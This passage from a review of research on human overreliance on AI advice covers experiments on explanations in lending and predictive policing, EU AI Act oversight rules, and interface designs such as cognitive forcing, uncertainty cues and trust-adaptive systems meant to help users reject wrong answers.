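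Trust ratings would not have revealed the overreliance. On Körber's questionnaire, the dashboard and the two simpler chatbots raised scores only for how understandable and predictable the system was. General trust did not change significantly. Scores tended to be lower with the GPT-4 chatbot than with the other explanation interfaces, even though its users abandoned correct answers most often.

He and colleagues suggest that the interfaces gave people an illusion of understanding, and that a more human-like conversation strengthened it, but the experiment did not test this directly. People may also have been tired after questioning a chatbot about ten applications, or have assumed that a system able to answer so many questions must know more about lending than they did.

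### Predictive policing

A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repays, but police may never learn what would have happened if they had sent a patrol elsewhere. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, studied explanations in policing with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience. The team recruited retired officers because serving ones hesitated to take part while the European Union's new AI law was under discussion.

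In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, chose where on a map to send a patrol, saw a simulated AI's choice, and made a final decision within three minutes. Some saw no explanation of the AI's choice, while others saw a text explanation, a visual one or both. The explanations included the AI's confidence, the main factors in its choice (such as past crimes or the weather), and a similar earlier case.

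None of the explanations helped the officers or the 180 other participants follow the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Officers who saw both text and visuals reported more trust than the other officers, averaging 61 compared with 41 on a scale from −100 to 100. But only about three officers saw each type of explanation, so one or two individuals could account for the difference. Among the other participants, the explanations had no detectable effect on trust, although they rated the visual and combined explanations as more useful than no explanation.

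The design left explanations little chance to succeed. The researchers decided in advance which place was correct in each of the eight rounds. The AI was right in two of the four rounds in which it supposedly had good data about the area, and in two of the four in which it did not, so a participant who paid attention to the quality of its data would have gained nothing. The investigation notes were a better guide, because they always pointed to the correct place in the four rounds where they described the participant as experienced in the area.

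Participants' written comments may be more informative than their scores. Half of the officers said they followed their own reasoning first and looked at the AI's choice afterwards. One objected to the whole idea because "you cannot train a system to do policing", an objection that no explanation of an individual choice would answer. In the other group, 12 people admitted that they went along with the AI when its explanation was hard to follow.

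Rejecting the AI on principle is also not necessarily underreliance. Predictive policing systems learn from records of where police found crime, which depend partly on where police looked. If a system keeps sending patrols to the same neighbourhoods, they will record more crime there, and the new records will seem to confirm its predictions. Mehrotra and colleagues cite earlier research on this feedback loop. An officer could accept every prediction that matches the records and still be relying on a biased system.

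### Legal duties in the European Union

Strong and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to monitor high-risk AI systems and intervene when necessary. Article 14 names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of it. The trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness alone may not prevent overreliance.

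Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could be a loan applicant whose bank uses AI to assess creditworthiness. The applicant receives the explanation after the decision, whereas the experiments above tested explanations given to the people making decisions, so they don't show whether an applicant could use one to spot a mistake.

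Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both duties were to apply to lending from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the oversight requirements for such uses to as late as December 2027. For AI in medical devices that need an independent safety assessment, the oversight requirements were originally due to start in August 2027, so they do not yet apply in December 2026.

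## Interface changes that help users reject wrong answers

Putting an alarming warning on every AI answer would make users reject more wrong answers, but probably more right ones too. An interface change helps users tell right answers from wrong ones only if it raises d′. If it only raises c, users become more reluctant to accept any answer, which may be worthwhile where errors do serious harm but doesn't help them judge a particular case. Raees and Papangelis report that several remedies researchers have tried had a neutral or negative effect on appropriate reliance.

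### Making people think before they accept

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", known as cognitive forcing functions, to interrupt hasty conclusions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions with 199 online workers. Participants were shown photographs of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. It identified the right ingredient to remove 75 per cent of the time. When it failed, that ingredient was missing from its list, so users could spot the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

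In the ordinary designs, users saw the advice and its explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or record their own answer. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
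| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse with wrong advice than with no advice. On the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, so users must have lost some right answers elsewhere. The averages imply how often they were correct when the AI was right:

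ordinary explanations: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.72

cognitive forcing: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.67

With these figures, d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.5 and c from about −0.5 to −0.2. Forcing seems to have made people warier and somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, but these estimates are rough because they are based on rounded averages.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, users found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 out of 5, versus 2.64), but the drops in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. Both drops were significant among people who enjoy demanding mental work. The researchers also found that these people benefited most, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their accuracy in choosing the ingredient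 by 21 points, and everyone else's by 17. The two groups clearly differed only on the full decision.

Cognitive forcing can also direct users' attention to a particular weakness. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing along with its draft. Asking about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, though users thought it more helpful. Asking both kinds of question brought no further benefit. A fall in overreliance doesn't by itself show that people became better at recognising good plans.

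### Changing how a language model gives advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of presenting advice from GPT-4o. Their 400 participants answered two law-school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, before and after seeing advice that was often wrong.

One version of the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability, with the strongest colour for those below about 37 per cent. The last gave the reasoning but left users to work out the answer. The table includes only law-school questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The values of d′ and c come from the reported rates.

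| Version | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Highlighting mainly made people more cautious. The reminder looks better, and was the only version that significantly improved the researchers' combined measure of appropriate reliance (p = 0.04). That evidence is weak after so many comparisons, especially with only two questions, and the reminder did not significantly improve the measure on the jars. The reminder was also the same for every answer, so it could have helped only by making people read more carefully.

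Final accuracy on the law-school questions did not differ significantly between the versions. One reason may be how Bo and colleagues counted appropriate reliance. If a participant's first answer was wrong and the advice was a different wrong answer, rejecting the advice counted as a success. Because only 36 per cent of first answers were right, many of the rejections counted as successes would have left a wrong answer in place.

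In the jar task, leaving out the answer made participants less willing to accept advice but no better at judging when to accept it. When the advice was better than their own estimate, 91 per cent of participants given ordinary advice moved towards it, compared with 67 per cent of those who had to finish the calculation themselves. When the advice was no better, the figures were 85 and 57 per cent. In both versions, d′, which measures how well participants distinguished the two cases, was about 0.3.

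Highlighting also lowered users' ratings of the advice's accuracy and helpfulness. A word can have a low probability because the model had several good ways to phrase something, so highlighting does not necessarily mark a doubtful claim. Participants knew that the colours indicated uncertainty, but not how the researchers had calculated it.

### Telling users about a model's limitations

A developer can tell users in advance where a model fails, instead of interrupting them. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested this with 418 people in the UK who were not medical experts. Each participant saw a model's predictions for 15 skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score, which reflected how closely the image resembled the model's training data.

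Before rating any predictions, one group of participants saw no examples, a second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. Participants then rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

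The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and six benchmarks of the model's performance. The group that learned about the limitations differed significantly in calibration from the group that saw no examples, on three benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. Its trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen examples without the warning, so the warning may have added little. A general trust questionnaire showed no effect once the analysis accounted for participants' earlier attitudes.

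Calibration did not measurably improve over the 15 cases. However, participants never found out the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from, and the researchers could not reliably estimate how calibration changed over time.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The choice of cases explained about 31 per cent of the variation in calibration of the trust ratings, and the introduction added about 3 per cent. Part of the cases' effect on calibration arises because the model's accuracy differed between the sets of cases, so someone who gave every set the same rating would have seemed better calibrated on some than on others. The cases explained about 6 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction added 5 per cent.

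Better calibration of this kind would not necessarily help users reject wrong predictions, because a user's ratings can match a model's overall accuracy even if they are no higher for its right predictions than for its wrong ones.

### Showing uncertainty and disagreement

In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) studied a more elaborate display of uncertainty with 196 people. Participants imagined choosing a program to recognise handwritten digits. One group saw only accuracy figures. The other also saw a map of the whole dataset that marked where each program was uncertain (a global explanation). Beside it were individual digits that the program had labelled certain or uncertain (local explanations).

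People who saw the maps rated the program with less uncertainty 0.6 points higher for trust on a six-point scale. Newen and colleagues take this as evidence that the display supports trust calibration. But a program can look certain because it is overconfident, and someone who counts uncertain points would then trust it too much. The favoured program also gave more sensible labels, marking badly written digits as uncertain, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two cues. When asked what guided them, 36 people mentioned the number of uncertain points and 29 mentioned the individual digits.

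The maps did not make people more satisfied or more trusting than accuracy figures did. The paper describes greater mistrust of the maps as statistically significant, but the reported p-value is 0.07. Participants only rated whole programs or their explanations, so the study did not measure whether they could spot a misread digit.

A system that combines several kinds of data can reveal uncertainty by showing where its parts disagree. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged prices with an AI that analysed photographs and specifications. Some saw only the AI's combined conclusion, while others also saw its separate conclusions from each source. Seeing the separate conclusions led people to follow the AI more when the two agreed, whether it was right or wrong, but made no difference when they conflicted.

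The experimenters had made the AI right 75 per cent of the time under both agreement and conflict, so agreement was no guide to accuracy. Their result shows that people treat agreement as proof without checking whether it is reliable. The experiment can't show how useful the display would be in a system where conflicts did signal errors.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made users less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording. If a model uses such phrases equally often with right and wrong answers, they can only make users more cautious in general.

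### Systems that respond to the user's trust

All these displays look the same whether or not the user trusts the system. A run-time trust system instead keeps estimates of the user's trust and the machine's trustworthiness, and intervenes when the two diverge. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built one around a chatbot for legal, financial and hiring tasks.

CRiDiT calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The user's score depends mostly on whether they accept the chatbot's answers, with a smaller contribution from their ratings, so it is closer to reliance than to trust. The machine's score starts at 0.925, taken from a general knowledge test, and changes with evidence about its answers. The system then calculates:

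trust gap = user's score − machine's score

In legal tasks, a gap above 0.06 counts as overtrust and one below −0.06 as undertrust. The system can respond by showing a fixed warning or by prompting the chatbot to correct or explain its answer. In the test, a hidden observer chose these prompts, planted flaws in some of the answers and judged how serious the flaws were.

The table follows a participant without legal training through the main steps of one logged session.

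| Step | Event | User's score | Machine's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session begins | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 3 | Observer plants a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| 4 | User reports more trust | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | Observer plants another flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | User's trust falls | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
| 8 | Chatbot corrects its answer | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |
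| 9 | User notices an inconsistency in the correction | 0.650 | 0.730 | −0.080 |
| 10 | User has seen an explanation | 0.737 | 0.730 | +0.007 |

CRiDiT classified all 15 participants, including this one, as undertrusting before the conversation began, because the machine's starting score was higher than any of theirs. The largest gap, at step 5, is also misleading, because CRiDiT lowered the machine's score and recorded overtrust before the user had seen the flawed answer.

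Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the test can show how the software behaves but not whether it helps users, because it had only 15 people and 144 logged steps and did not assign interventions at random. The fixed warning to verify the output seems to have done little. When it appeared alone during apparent overtrust, the user's score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of overtrust, but by raising the machine's score. They improve the answer without making the user any better at finding the next mistake.

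*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) provides better evidence that adapting to users' trust can help. Participants learned the right answer after each question and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In one experiment, 60 people answered science questions with advice from a small language model. For half of them, the model gave a reason for its answer when their trust was below 5 and, where it could, a reason for the alternative when their trust was above 8. A dual explanation would have given reasons for both answers every time.

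When trust was low, people rejected 44 per cent of right advice with this system and 65 per cent without it. When trust was high, they accepted 42 per cent of wrong advice with it and 56 per cent without it. Across all these moments, the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong advice was about 32 percentage points with the system and about 17 without it.

The wider gap suggests better discrimination but doesn't prove it. A user who accepts nearly everything, or nearly nothing, can widen the gap by moving towards a moderate acceptance rate, with no change in d′. The system could also have changed which people reported high or low trust, so the moments compared may not be equivalent.

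In other experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason found that a ten-second pause reduced overreliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce underreliance when trust was low. The message was also false, because the AI did no extra reasoning. Always showing supporting explanations made doctors' diagnoses less accurate.

The system works only if it has an accurate measure of the user's trust. Five methods of estimating trust from the record of earlier answers had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.51 with the trust users reported, and were poor at detecting very high or low trust. A product would therefore have to keep asking users how much they trust it. High trust can also be appropriate, as the paper notes, because the AI may be much better than the user at the task.

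### Checking claims before users see them

Software could do some of the checking by splitting an explanation into claims, looking up each citation to see whether it exists and supports the claim, and redoing any arithmetic. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a simple division would have exposed the false claim about Brazil's share of South America's population.

When the software finds an error in an explanation, it can make the model reconsider its answer, which may give the user a better one. Repairing only the explanation removes a clue that the answer may be wrong. Participants in that experiment accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, so removing the contradictions could increase overreliance. A label such as "sources checked" carries a similar risk, because the model can still draw a wrong conclusion from a real source.

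Two experiments with users come close to testing a program that checks citations and figures and then blocks or flags an answer. *PaperTrail* showed people claims beside the evidence for them, and Costello and colleagues restricted an AI to accurate arguments. Bo and colleagues criticise technical research on reducing false statements and calibrating confidence for often relying on benchmarks or simulated users, which can't show how real users will respond.

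### Time, effort and rejected good advice

Rejecting good advice can cancel most of the benefit of a check. Suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a checker flags half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. A user who rejects everything flagged avoids 10 errors but also rejects 8 right answers. Total mistakes fall only from 20 to 18, unless the user can find the right answer to some of the flagged questions.

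Cognitive forcing has the same problem. In the experiment on meals, it raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and, by the calculation above, lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. The two effects balance when:

19 × share of wrong answers = 5 × share of right answers

This happens when the AI is right about 79 per cent of the time. If users behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, forcing would lead to fewer correct decisions. It could still be worthwhile where accepting an error does more harm than rejecting good advice.

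These interface changes differ in how much time they take. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to 100 decisions, and Buçinca and colleagues found that it had no significant advantage over a button that users could click immediately. On the jar task, participants who had to finish the calculation themselves spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those given ordinary advice, relative to the time spent on their first estimate. A reminder takes almost no time to read, but people may learn to ignore it after seeing it hundreds of times.

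Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest interventions for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A language model's confidence could help identify those cases, since in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments it separated right answers from wrong ones much better than users did.
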